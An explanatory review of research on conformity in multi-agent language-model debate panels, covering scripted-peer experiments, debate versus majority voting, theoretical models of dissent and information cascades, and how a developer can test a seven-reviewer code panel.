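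The control also shows that debate made GPT-4o's majority vote no more accurate overall than reconsideration alone. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right on 76.22% in the blind round and on 77.35% after either reconsideration or a full exchange of answers and reasons. On 107 questions the majority was right after the exchange but wrong after reconsideration, and on another 107 the reverse was true. The exchange also used 57% more tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) than reconsideration.

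### The same answer without a speaker

A scripted peer combines a speaker with a statement that a certain answer is correct. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two by removing the speaker. They tested six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. After a model's first answer, they inserted six identical lines endorsing a wrong option, such as "The answer is B", without naming a source, and asked again.

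The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers. They abandoned 10.3% when asked only to double-check, and 19.7% when the inserted lines were neutral reminders, such as to review the question carefully. Attributing the six statements to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the 66.5% rate to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of "expert professors" raised it to 79.4%, which is one reason to keep such titles out of a debate.

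On these averages, adding plain speakers either made no difference or weakened the effect, but this varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 91.8% of its right answers when shown the bare lines and 60.9% when the lines came from numbered people. For Llama-3.1-8B, the speakers strengthened the effect, raising the share from 68.6% to 77.8%.

Further controls suggest that the models treated the lines as evidence. When the lines named an option that didn't exist, the rate was 15.2%. Presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference raised it to 80.4%. In a separate comparison on two models, attributing the lines to an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. The influence therefore looks more informational than normative, although 52.0% is still high for lines attributed to a random string.

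Part of the effect may come from disruption. Even when the six lines repeated a model's right answer, the models abandoned it in 25.7% of cases, compared with 10.3% when asked to double-check. The size of the effect also depends on the format. When Hu and Qu hid the answer options from two of the models, the bare lines led to harmful revisions in 75.4% of cases, but this was only 26.5 points more than a plain request to double-check.

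In tests on the same two models, a single bare statement of the wrong answer reversed 91.6% of right answers, compared with 51.3% for a single named speaker. A panel's debate transcript that restates the majority's answer in every reply and again in a summary might therefore add to the pressure without adding evidence. Hu and Qu tested single inserted blocks of text, so this remains a conjecture about real debates.

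### Whether harm exceeds benefit

Qu and colleagues found that peers mislead agents more than they correct them, while Hao and colleagues counted more corrections than new errors. Much of the difference between these findings comes from how many peers agreed with the agent.

In Qu's main test, all six peers contradicted the agent's first answer. In Hao's panels, the disagreement arose naturally, and many agents had at least one peer who gave the same first answer. The table groups Hao's stable agents by how many of their four peers gave the same first answer, and shows how often they adopted a peer's answer after seeing the answers without reasons. The last column includes only agents with at least one right peer, since the others had no right answer to adopt.

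| Other agents with the same first answer | Right answers changed to a peer's wrong one | Wrong answers changed to a peer's right one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| One | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| Two | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| Three | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| Average with equal weights for both columns | 24.4% | 33.1% |

Harm exceeded benefit when an agent stood alone, as in Qu's experiment, but benefit exceeded harm when the agent had any support. Right answers tended to have more supporters, which would have affected an overall comparison. Hao and colleagues therefore averaged both columns with the same weights, based on how common each level of support was in the two groups combined. With these weights, benefit was 8.75 points higher than harm.

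Unanimous peers can also do more good than harm. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 openly available models with 14 to 70 billion parameters against unanimous scripted peers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the models abandoned 25.1% of their right answers when the peers were wrong and corrected 59.6% of their wrong answers when the peers were right. Benefit also exceeded harm on two harder sets of questions. These models were larger than Qu's, and the rates, unlike Qu's, have no baseline subtracted. Either difference could help explain the contrasting results.

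Even if debate helps on average, it may not help a correct minority, because the average includes cases where the right answer has many supporters. In Hao's panels, a lone agent with the right answer gave it up about two times in three. A lone right peer also did not often convert others. When Hao and colleagues scripted the peers for agents that had started out wrong, one right peer among four raised accuracy from 5.6% to only 14.0%. Two right peers raised it to 61.2%, and three to 89.2%.

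### Whether one ally helps

In Hao's table, agents with the right answer abandon it 68.4% of the time when no other agent shares it and 41.6% of the time when one other agent does. This resembles Asch's finding that people conform less when they have an ally, but right answers with more supporters probably belong to easier questions. Only an experiment that adds an ally on the same question can isolate the ally's effect.

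Experiments on whether agents abandon right answers under a majority have produced conflicting results. Hussain and Nielbo found that when four peers all gave the same wrong answer, agents that had been right switched to it 22.8% of the time on MMLU. The rate fell to 15.3% when one of the peers gave the right answer instead. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it fell from 71.0% to 54.9% with one such dissenter. Both drops are proportionally much smaller than the one Asch found when he added a dissenter in his experiments on people.

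Soffer and colleagues tested 12 openly available models with seven peers that gave wrong answers. They told each model that it and its peers belonged to the same group, for example that all were AI assistants. The models conformed on 16.7% of trials without an ally and on 16.4% with an ally from that group. Weng and colleagues found that a lone dissenter made Qwen2-72B more likely to follow the majority after the peers had built up a good record. The rate at which it gave up right answers rose from about 30% to 39.9%.

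A developer therefore can't assume that the second objector in the panel of seven will protect the first, and has to test the models in the actual panel.

### Knowledge, guesses and model size

A right answer may also be a lucky guess, which a model has little reason to defend. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses make up about 12% of right answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA, the larger set from which GPQA-Diamond comes. To separate guesses from answers a model knew, they picked out the right answers it kept when only one peer contradicted it. Four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the other right answers. Guessing inflates the overall rates, but models also gave up answers they seemed to know.

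Model size doesn't reliably predict how often agents abandon right answers under a majority. In BenchForm, larger models in a family tended to be more independent. But with Hu and Qu's bare lines, Qwen2.5-1.5B abandoned 62.1% of its right answers, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 91.8%. In Ni and Zou's experiment with unstated middle steps, Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers 8% of the time and Qwen3.6-27B did so 39% of the time. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between conformity and a model's number of active parameters.

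In the same study, accuracy predicted conformity better. More accurate models conformed less on MMLU (a correlation of −0.64), and the correlation across the 57 subjects, averaged over the models, was −0.92. Models tended to conform more in subjects where they were less accurate, which is sensible if their peers are more accurate but harmful if the peers share a mistake.

A model that reasons before answering can check its peers' answers against its own reasoning. Soffer and colleagues found that reasoning first halved conformity to wrong peers without group labels, from 13.3% to 6.7%. In Qu's experiment, it cut harmful revisions from 63.9% to 36.5% when six peers were wrong, but it also cut beneficial revisions from 52.7% to 32.5% when six peers were right. Hussain and Nielbo found that it helped models both resist wrong peers and accept right ones only in subjects such as mathematics and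 physics, where a model can work out the answer.

### The strongest models of 2026

Most of these figures come from small models or older ones such as GPT-4o. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six much stronger models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon.

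Each model first filled in ten sentence blanks, in the style of an American college entrance exam, 100 times each to show which words it would choose by itself. It then answered a multiple-choice version 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the answers of one, two, five or ten scripted participants. These participants always chose whichever of the two words being compared the model had picked less often. The 100 trials alone serve the same purpose as a re-ask control, because they measure how much the answers vary without peers.

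When the model had written the less popular word at least 5% of the time, one participant raised that word's share by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Ten participants had little more effect than five.

The models also moved toward words they had never written, provided the words were similar in meaning to their favourite. With ten participants, the average shift was 30 points for a word close in meaning, 24 for a moderately close one and zero for a distant one.

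Several words can reasonably fill such a blank, so these shifts aren't harmful revisions, but they suggest that a strong model resists an absurd consensus and follows a plausible one. Asch's line task was easy and its majority was obviously wrong, so a similar test could make strong models look safer than they are. A panel's wrong majority will often favour an answer that the dissenter also finds plausible, such as passing a median function that has a subtle rounding error, especially if the agents are copies of the same model.

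### A test for a particular panel

A developer can combine these controls in one test that reuses the questions from the blind-vote counts, such as a mix of correct functions and functions with known bugs. Each agent should first answer every question alone several times, to show where it is reliably right and where it is guessing.

The developer should build the wrong majority from mistakes that other panel members actually made in the blind round, and include their reasons if agents will see reasons in the debate. Invented mistakes may be too easy to reject, and reasons can greatly affect whether an agent adopts a wrong answer. Hao and colleagues showed three models a wrong answer from one peer on questions chosen because GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead on them. Adding a plausible false explanation raised adoption of the wrong answer from 64.4% to 87.0% in GPT-4o, from 20.0% to 37.2%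 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% in Qwen3-Plus.

The agent then answers again in separate calls, each starting from the same first answer and ending with the same request. For a panel of seven, the calls are these:

| What the agent sees before it answers again | What the developer learns |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | How often the answer changes without peers |
| The wrong answer, repeated with no speaker | How much the text alone changes |
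| Six peers giving the wrong answer | How many right answers the agent loses to a majority |
| Five peers giving the wrong answer and one the right answer | Whether an ally protects the agent |
| Six peers giving the right answer, on questions the agent first got wrong | Whether the agent accepts correction |

Hu and Qu recommend reporting the first three results separately, along with the difference between the second and third. The last row matters because an agent that never changes its answer would score perfectly on the other rows but be useless in a discussion.

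Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 200 known bugs. It withdraws 16 of these findings (8%) when asked again, 70 (35%) after reading the opposing verdict repeated without attribution, and 84 (42%) after reading that verdict from six peers. Conformity accounts for 34 percentage points of the final rate. The repeated text alone produces 27 of those points, and attributing it to peers adds the other 7. With 200 bugs, the 42% rate has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the developer may need to test more bugs to be sure that the attribution has any effect.

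The plain re-ask, which repeats the question without showing peers' answers, is particularly important when there are only two possible verdicts. A reviewer who drops an objection can only move to "pass", so every change by a dissenter looks like a move toward the majority. We can only tell how many of these changes would have happened anyway by measuring how often reviewers change their verdicts in the plain re-ask.

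A scripted unanimous majority is a deliberately hard test, so the developer should also run the real panel on the same questions. Grouping the answer changes by how many agents initially gave the same answer, as Hao and colleagues did, shows how agents respond when they hold an answer alone or with one other agent. The developer should then compare the panel's final accuracy with the accuracy of a vote taken after each agent has reconsidered on its own. If the two are equal, as they were for GPT-4o, the exchange has used extra computation without improving the decision.

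## Deciding whether the agents should discuss at all

Once the seven reviewers have voted five to two to pass the faulty median function, the developer can accept that vote or let them read one another's verdicts and vote again. Discussion could correct the decision, because either objector can point out that the function returns 1 instead of 1.5 for a list containing 1 and 2. It could also lead both objectors to drop their objections. Either way, discussion takes more computation than counting the existing votes.

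### When one right member is enough

Yilun Du and colleagues popularized debate among language models in 2023, usually with several copies of one model and two or three rounds. They reported that debate produced more accurate answers than either a single copy or a vote on the copies' first answers.

Research on human groups gives a reason to expect this. In the 1980s the psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that groups working on mathematical problems usually adopted the right answer if even one member had it. On vocabulary or general knowledge questions, a member with the right answer usually needed at least one supporter. Laughlin attributed the difference to mathematical answers being demonstrable. In 1986 he and Alan Ellis listed four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable: the members accept the same rules for judging answers, the group has enough information, members who are wrong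 can recognize the right answer, and the member who is right has the ability, time and motivation to show it.

The rounding error seems to meet all four conditions. Every reviewer knows what a median is and has the code, and one short example exposes the bug. But the example helps only if the other reviewers work through it. Every faulty program in Shu's code reviews failed on some input that an objector could have named, yet three rounds of debate reduced the number of wrong majorities only from 24 to 22.

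### Voting on first answers

The gains Du and colleagues reported could come from counting several answers or from the exchange between agents. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated these effects by giving seven tests to panels of five copies of one model and comparing a vote on the first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. The table shows accuracy with two rounds in which every agent saw all the others' responses.

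| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Qwen2.5-7B, debate | Llama-3.1-8B, vote | Llama-3.1-8B, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 94.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
| Professional medicine | 79.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Formal logic | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation of a text) | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
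| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 83.0% | 85.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| HH-RLHF (better of two replies) | 48.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Average | 76.9% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

A single copy averaged 72.1% for Qwen and 62.0% for Llama. On average, the vote beat every form of debate that Choi and colleagues tried, including versions in which each agent saw only some of the others' responses or a central agent combined the responses.

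For Qwen, this lead comes entirely from the arithmetic test. Without that test, the vote averages 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Each test had only 100 to 300 questions, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

On the arithmetic problems, reading four other calculations seems to have disrupted the agents' own. The limit of 512 tokens per reply may also have contributed to the result. Conformity can't explain it. Qwen's first vote was right on 99 of the 100 problems, so agents that followed the most common answer would have been right nearly every time.

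Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how the final answers are extracted. When Choi and colleagues used Du and colleagues' extraction rule, Qwen scored 75.3% on GSM8K with debate and 67.0% with voting. When they instead told the agents to give the final answer in a fixed format, Qwen scored 88.7% with debate and 94.0% with voting. Some early results favouring debate may therefore reflect correct answers that a program failed to extract.

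The choice between voting and debate mattered less with stronger models. For GPT-4 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, voting and debate with all responses visible scored within two percentage points of each other on every test.

### Why average belief may not move

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple mathematical model of debate. Each agent keeps a score for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total score. Suppose five agents each start with a score of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Each agent gives the right answer with probability 3/5.

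In a debate round, each agent adds one point to an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. Of the five answers, it can expect 5 × 0.6 = 3 to be right and 2 to be wrong. Its expected scores are then 6 and 4, and the right answer's share is still 0.6. In general, if the scores add up to A, the right answer's share is p, and there are N agents, then

expected new share = (pA + pN) / (A + N) = p.

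The share can still move in any one debate. If all five agents are right, it rises to 8/10, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 3/10. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the rises and falls cancel. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Discussion can make a vote less accurate even though the average belief stays the same. In this example, a majority of the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time, but after one round of discussion a majority vote is right 66.7% of the time. The round makes no agent more reliable on average, but it correlates their errors, because all five add the same points to their scores and an unlucky round misleads them all.

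The proof needs two assumptions. First, the agents whose answers an agent reads must, on average, be exactly as likely to be right as that agent. This holds if all the agents start with the same scores and see every answer. Second, the agents must count answers without judging the reasons for them, so a right answer with a proof adds one point, the same as a wrong answer with a bad argument. The second assumption rules out Laughlin's route to the truth, in which an agent demonstrates that its answer is right, so the theorem can't show that demonstration doesn't work.

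Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but it changed in some of their tests. On formal logic, Qwen's agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. On arithmetic, Llama's agents rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first two rounds. Qwen's series for arithmetic starts at 54.0%, while a single copy working alone was right 81.4% of the time, so the figures seem to begin after the first exchange and to leave out the largest change.

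A debate that favours correct answers could be much more accurate. When Choi and colleagues fixed an agent's answer as soon as it was right, average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. This requires the answer key, so they also tested two practical rules that favour the previous round's majority. In one, an agent that agrees with that majority keeps its answer. In the other, each agent adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. These rules raised accuracy to 75.2% and 75.8% respectively, still below the 76.9% of the first vote, and both would make it harder for a correct minority to prevail.

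### When repeated answers outweigh the question

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) analyses debate among agents that treat each response as evidence about the right interpretation of the question. An agent starts with odds between two interpretations. For each response it reads, it multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the response is under the first interpretation than under the second.

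Suppose a reviewer's own reading of the code makes "faulty" ten times as likely as "sound", and a peer is twice as likely to approve a sound function as a faulty one. Five approvals multiply the odds of "sound" by 2^5, or 32, so the reviewer now favours "sound" by 3.2 to 1. This would be correct if the five approvals were independent. If they came from five copies that always make the same mistake, they would carry no more information than one approval, and the reviewer should still favour "faulty" by 5 to 1.

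Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar responses grows without limit, the idea they share comes to determine an agent's next answer, regardless of the question. They also prove that the expected accuracy at the end of a debate falls as more agents share a misconception. Neither proof quantifies these effects for a panel of seven. In their experiments, four models read 11 scripted responses, and each model became more likely to give an answer as more of the responses gave it.

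One of Estornell and Liu's remedies is to show agents only the five responses that differ most from one another. This reduced the majority's influence, and it should tend to keep a lone objection in view. They combined it with keeping the responses most relevant to the question and having a model list and correct the errors in each response. Together, the three changes raised the accuracy of six GPT-3.5 agents on MMLU from 74% with ordinary debate to 79%. A single agent scored 73%. Estornell and Liu did not report how a vote on the agents' first answers would have scored, so we can't tell how much of either debate method's gain over a single agent came from discussion.

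### Debates that lost to simpler methods

Wynn and colleagues compared votes before and after debate in ten panels of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some panels used copies of one model and others mixed models. On CommonsenseQA, all ten panels did worse after debate, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On MMLU, seven did worse and three did better. On GSM8K, six did better and four did worse.

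This pattern fits Laughlin's account, since an agent can show that a math answer is correct more easily than it can show which word best describes the reputation of a product that doesn't last. But Choi and colleagues saw the largest losses in mathematics, so a question's subject isn't enough to predict whether debate will help. Many of the individual changes Wynn and colleagues measured were also within their margins of error.

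A panel can improve through debate and still be less accurate than a single model. In a panel with one copy of each model, debate raised accuracy on MMLU from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone answered 82.6% of the questions correctly.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked whether agents need peers to improve their answers. They ran panels of ten copies of one model on GSM-Hard, a set of math problems with unusually large numbers, and on difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Over three rounds, the agents revised their answers alone, after reading one another's answers and reasoning, or after reading reasoning about unrelated problems. A vote then chose the final answer.

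| Test and model | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

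Debate never beat revising alone, though the two differences for Llama were small enough to be chance. Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent had to read what nine others wrote. Debate still didn't beat revising alone when Qwen's agents saw only two or four peers.

Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard resembles Qwen's in arithmetic. Its agents abandoned 70% of their right answers after reading their peers' responses. They did so more because the debate confused them than because a majority persuaded them, since they agreed with one another less than agents that had revised alone.

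These panels were a poor test of whether agents with the right answer can persuade the others. All ten agents were copies of one small model, and each saw at most 140 tokens of a peer's reasoning, a limit that may have cut off the decisive step of a long calculation.

Among the openly available models that Li and colleagues examined, however, debate corrected a wrong majority about three times as often as it overturned a correct one. A useful theory has to explain why some panels recover from a wrong majority and others don't.

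### A threshold for recovery

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, propose such a theory. Their equations describe a large group choosing between a right and a wrong answer. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and sees the public answers of at least three others. Three rates determine whether a few right agents can win over a group that is almost entirely wrong:

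- The withholding rate, c, is the chance that an agent publicly gives the visible majority's answer when its own private answer was different.
- The internalization rate, a, is the chance that an agent that has done so also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- The net correction rate, γ, is the rate at which agents that see dissent move from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they move from right to wrong.

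Here c covers every agent that publicly switches to the majority view, including those that are then converted, so it is broader than withholding as defined earlier.

The net correction rate γ depends on two probabilities, ρ and r. An agent whose visible peers all disagree with it reconsiders with probability ρ, and proportionally less often if only some disagree. When it reconsiders, it reaches the right answer with probability r and the wrong one with probability 1 − r. Therefore γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1). With ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, γ is 0.6.

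Now take 100 agents that privately hold the right answer, scattered among a far larger number that are wrong, with c = 0.3 and a = 0.5:

1. Thirty of them publicly give the majority's answer. Fifteen of these adopt it privately, and the other 15 still hold the right answer.
2. The other 70 state the right answer. Everything they see contradicts them, so all 70 reconsider. Fifty-six stay right and 14 switch to the wrong answer.
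3. The 70 right statements make other agents reconsider. An agent that sees one dissenting statement among q reconsiders with probability ρ/q, and about q agents see each statement, so each statement prompts one reconsideration on average. Four fifths of these end at the right answer, which adds 56 agents.

The right answer now has 15 + 56 + 56 = 127 private holders, so the minority has grown by a factor of 1.27. With symbols in place of the numbers, the same three groups add up to

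growth factor = c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r)) + (1 − c)ρr = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The term ca is the share of the minority lost to internalization, and (1 − c)γ is the net gain from speaking up. The minority grows if the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. At c = 0.8, the growth factor is 1 − 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.72, so the right answer dies out.

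The factor gives the exact threshold but overstates the speed of change, because agents respond to statements from the previous round. With these values, the minority eventually grows by about 18% per round at c = 0.3 and shrinks by about 23% per round at c = 0.8.

If agents never internalize the answers they repeat, c* is 1, and a minority can recover at any withholding rate below 100%. If γ is zero or negative, the minority can't grow at all. With γ = 0 and no withholding, the growth factor is 1, similar to Choi and colleagues' theorem, in which the average belief doesn't change. A group that already agrees on the right answer is safe at any withholding rate as long as γ is positive. In these equations, withholding therefore causes harm mainly by preventing recovery from a wrong majority.

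### Testing the threshold on nine models

Mansuri and colleagues tested the theory on panels built from nine language models. In their main task, five agents had to choose the stronger of two job candidates. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, and the agents could identify the stronger one only by combining their private notes. Psychologists call this a hidden profile task. In each of three rounds, every agent posted a recommendation and could reveal one note, without giving any arguments. The researchers also asked each agent for its private answer in a separate call.

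They ran the task with agents instructed to dissent honestly, given no instruction, or instructed to value the group's cohesion. They then estimated c, a and γ from the logs for each combination of model and instruction. The gain from discussion, measured as the accuracy of the final vote minus that of the first, shrank as the withholding rate rose relative to the threshold. The ranking held when they estimated the rates from a random half of the tasks and measured the gain on the other half.

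The same relation appeared on HiddenBench, another set of hidden profiles, and on MedEInst, a set of medical diagnoses. It was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents combine facts from several documents to answer a question in their own words. Net correction there was negative in every setting, so the threshold was zero and the equations predicted no recovery, but discussion still brought a small gain. Mansuri and colleagues suggest this may be because wrong answers in free text vary, so no single one dominates, and because a document stays visible to every agent once one has shared it.

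The strength of an agent's evidence seems to affect whether it speaks up. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where every private clue rules out an option, and most on MedEInst, where most private clues are neutral and the crucial one is weak compared with the shared case description. Similarly, in Laughlin's groups, a member with a clear demonstration needed less support.

To test cause and effect, Mansuri and colleagues controlled the public answers of four models. When the software replaced each agent's public answer with the visible majority's, the gain nearly vanished. That is almost inevitable, since the final vote counts public answers and this rule keeps repeating the first majority. Publishing each agent's private answer instead was a more informative test, and it raised the gain only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave nearly the same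 answers in public and in private, so there was little hidden dissent to reveal.

Internalization is the larger obstacle for models that reason before answering. They withheld less than the other models, but they privately adopted the majority's answer so often that their thresholds were very low. They stayed above the threshold even when told to dissent honestly. They also tended to reveal notes that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini more often revealed enough evidence to settle the question, but used it less well.

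Mansuri and colleagues then switched reasoning off in five models and reduced it to the lowest setting in a sixth. Net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six. This seems to conflict with Soffer and colleagues' finding that reasoning halves conformity to wrong peers. The agents in Soffer's study, however, could work out the answers alone. Most agents in a hidden profile start with evidence that favors a wrong answer, and reasoning from it may only strengthen the mistake. The result is a reason to test both settings when agents hold different information, but not to switch reasoning off for a panel that reads the same code.

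### What the equations leave out

The equations track right and wrong answers but not the evidence behind them, so they underestimate how often a panel recovers from a wrong first majority. Mansuri and colleagues found that these recoveries happened when private clues reached the rest of the panel, which is probably the best reason for letting agents discuss at all.

The assumption that agents reconsider in proportion to the dissent they see has weak support. Mansuri and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts with the amounts of dissent shuffled and found a proportional response in only a minority of settings. GPT-4o-mini's private answers changed whether or not it saw any dissent. The estimated γ therefore measures which way the answers moved, and an agent might have changed some of them without reading what its peers wrote.

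The threshold is also meant for a large group of identical agents. In a panel of seven, the correct minority may be a single agent, and the correct view can be lost if that agent changes its answer by chance. Because a developer can estimate c* only from past discussions, c* can't replace a trial run.

### What an agent that gives in still represents

Ni and Zou found traces of an unstated middle step (such as Spain on the way to Madrid) in most models that had given in to scripted peers. To test whether the models could still use that step, they took agents that had given in and pushed their internal activations toward it.

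The push made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Pushing toward an unrelated country or city did so in 8% and 9% of cases, respectively. The push had no effect in the Gemma and Llama models. Ni and Zou chose the most effective strength of push after seeing the results, so these figures are probably somewhat high.

In the two Qwen models, then, part of the process for getting back to the right answer still worked. This doesn't show that the agents privately believed that answer, and a missing trace is also weak evidence about what they believed. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer, the middle step almost disappeared in three of the four models, even though nobody had tried to persuade them.

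Voting on the answers that ranked highest inside the models, instead of on their stated answers, didn't improve decisions in the first round of a debate. Ni and Zou compared the two votes for four models, letting three copies of each model debate freely. The vote on stated answers was at least as accurate for all four, for instance 76% against 71% for Qwen3.5-4B.

Ni and Zou's most practical finding comes from varying whether agents saw a first answer of their own. In the main experiment, an agent's first answer stayed in the prompt while its peers spoke. Ni and Zou repeated the test with that answer hidden, and again with agents that had not answered before. The table shows how often agents gave the same wrong answer as three unanimous peers.

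| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden | No first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Three of the four models were much more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it. A developer who shortens debate prompts by leaving out each agent's previous answer could therefore cause agents to abandon correct answers far more often. All of these agents started with correct answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether seeing a wrong first answer makes agents just as likely to keep it.

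The finding also affects how to read the internalization rates that Mansuri and colleagues reported. In their hiring task, the public call reminded each agent of its previous answer, but the private call did not. Some agents may have followed the majority in private because they lacked that reminder, which would make internalization look more common than it was.

### Conditions that favour discussion

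Discussion is most useful when the agents hold different pieces of the evidence. A vote only counts the conclusions each agent drew from its own piece, so if most of the pieces are misleading, more votes won't help. The agents have to share the evidence itself, not just their conclusions.

When all the agents have the same information, discussion is most promising if an agent with the right answer can give the others something to check, such as an input that makes the code fail or a line of a calculation. The agents' replies also need to be long enough for them to do the checking. If an agent can only say that the answer seems wrong, the others learn little except how many agents disagree, which a vote already takes into account.

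The blind vote helps decide which questions to discuss. If it is unanimous, no agent has a different answer to argue for, and having each agent review its answer alone takes less compute than a discussion. Discussion can help resolve a split vote, provided the agents state their objections and change from wrong to right more often than the reverse. For panels of small identical models, the evidence so far favours keeping the vote or letting each agent revise alone, unless a trial on questions with known answers shows that debate does better.

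The median function is a good candidate for discussion. The reviewers are split five to two, and the two objectors can give an input that takes one line to check. Before opening the discussion, the developer should make sure that each reviewer's prompt includes its own first verdict and that the other five receive the objectors' example in full.

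## Collecting independent answers first

All seven reviewers of the median function answered before any of them saw another's verdict, so two objections were on record when discussion began. In many agent systems, the agents instead share one conversation and answer in turn, so every agent except the first reads earlier verdicts before giving its own. Economists have shown that answering in turn can lead a group to the wrong answer even if every member reasons perfectly.

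### Answering in turn

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who choose between two options one after another. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals. For an agent reviewing a function, the signal is its own reading of the code.

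Suppose that the function is equally likely to be sound or faulty, that each agent's reading is right 70% of the time, and that the readings err independently. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. The reviewers then answer as follows:

1. The first agent has only its own reading, so it reports that.
2. The second agent can infer the first agent's reading from its verdict. If its own reading agrees, it gives the same verdict. If not, the two readings cancel out and it tosses a coin.
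3. If the first two verdicts agree, the third agent repeats them whatever it has read. Together they favour their answer by about 3 to 1 (the second may have come from a coin toss), while a contrary reading counts for only 2.3 to 1.
4. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third verdict, which would have been the same either way. It therefore faces the same choice as the third agent and repeats the verdict, as does every agent after it.

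Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third agent decides as if it were the first.

The first two verdicts are both right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 59.5%, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 19.5%. In the other 21% of cases they differ and the process restarts. A long sequence therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability

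19.5 / (59.5 + 19.5) = 24.7%.

This figure assumes that agents with balanced evidence toss a coin. If they always followed their own reading instead, two matching verdicts would mean two matching readings, and the probability would fall to 0.3² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 15.5%.

With the coin toss, the majority of seven agents answering in turn is right about 75% of the time, and a thousand agents would do no better. If the seven vote simultaneously, their majority is right 87% of the time, and with nine agents this rises to the jury theorem's figure of 90%.

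Agreement is also much weaker evidence when agents answer in turn. Seven such agents would be unanimous 79% of the time, and their unanimous verdicts would be right only 75% of the time. Seven simultaneous voters would rarely be unanimous, but when they were, they would be right 99.7% of the time. When the first two verdicts start a cascade toward the wrong answer, an average of about four of the seven agents have read the function correctly, so a simultaneous vote would often have produced a correct majority.

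The problem comes from seeing verdicts without the evidence behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later research, reports that people who can also see their predecessors' evidence almost certainly settle on the right answer eventually. Agents that post reasons could get some of this benefit, but only if they report what they found in the code before adopting someone else's verdict.

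### Who speaks first

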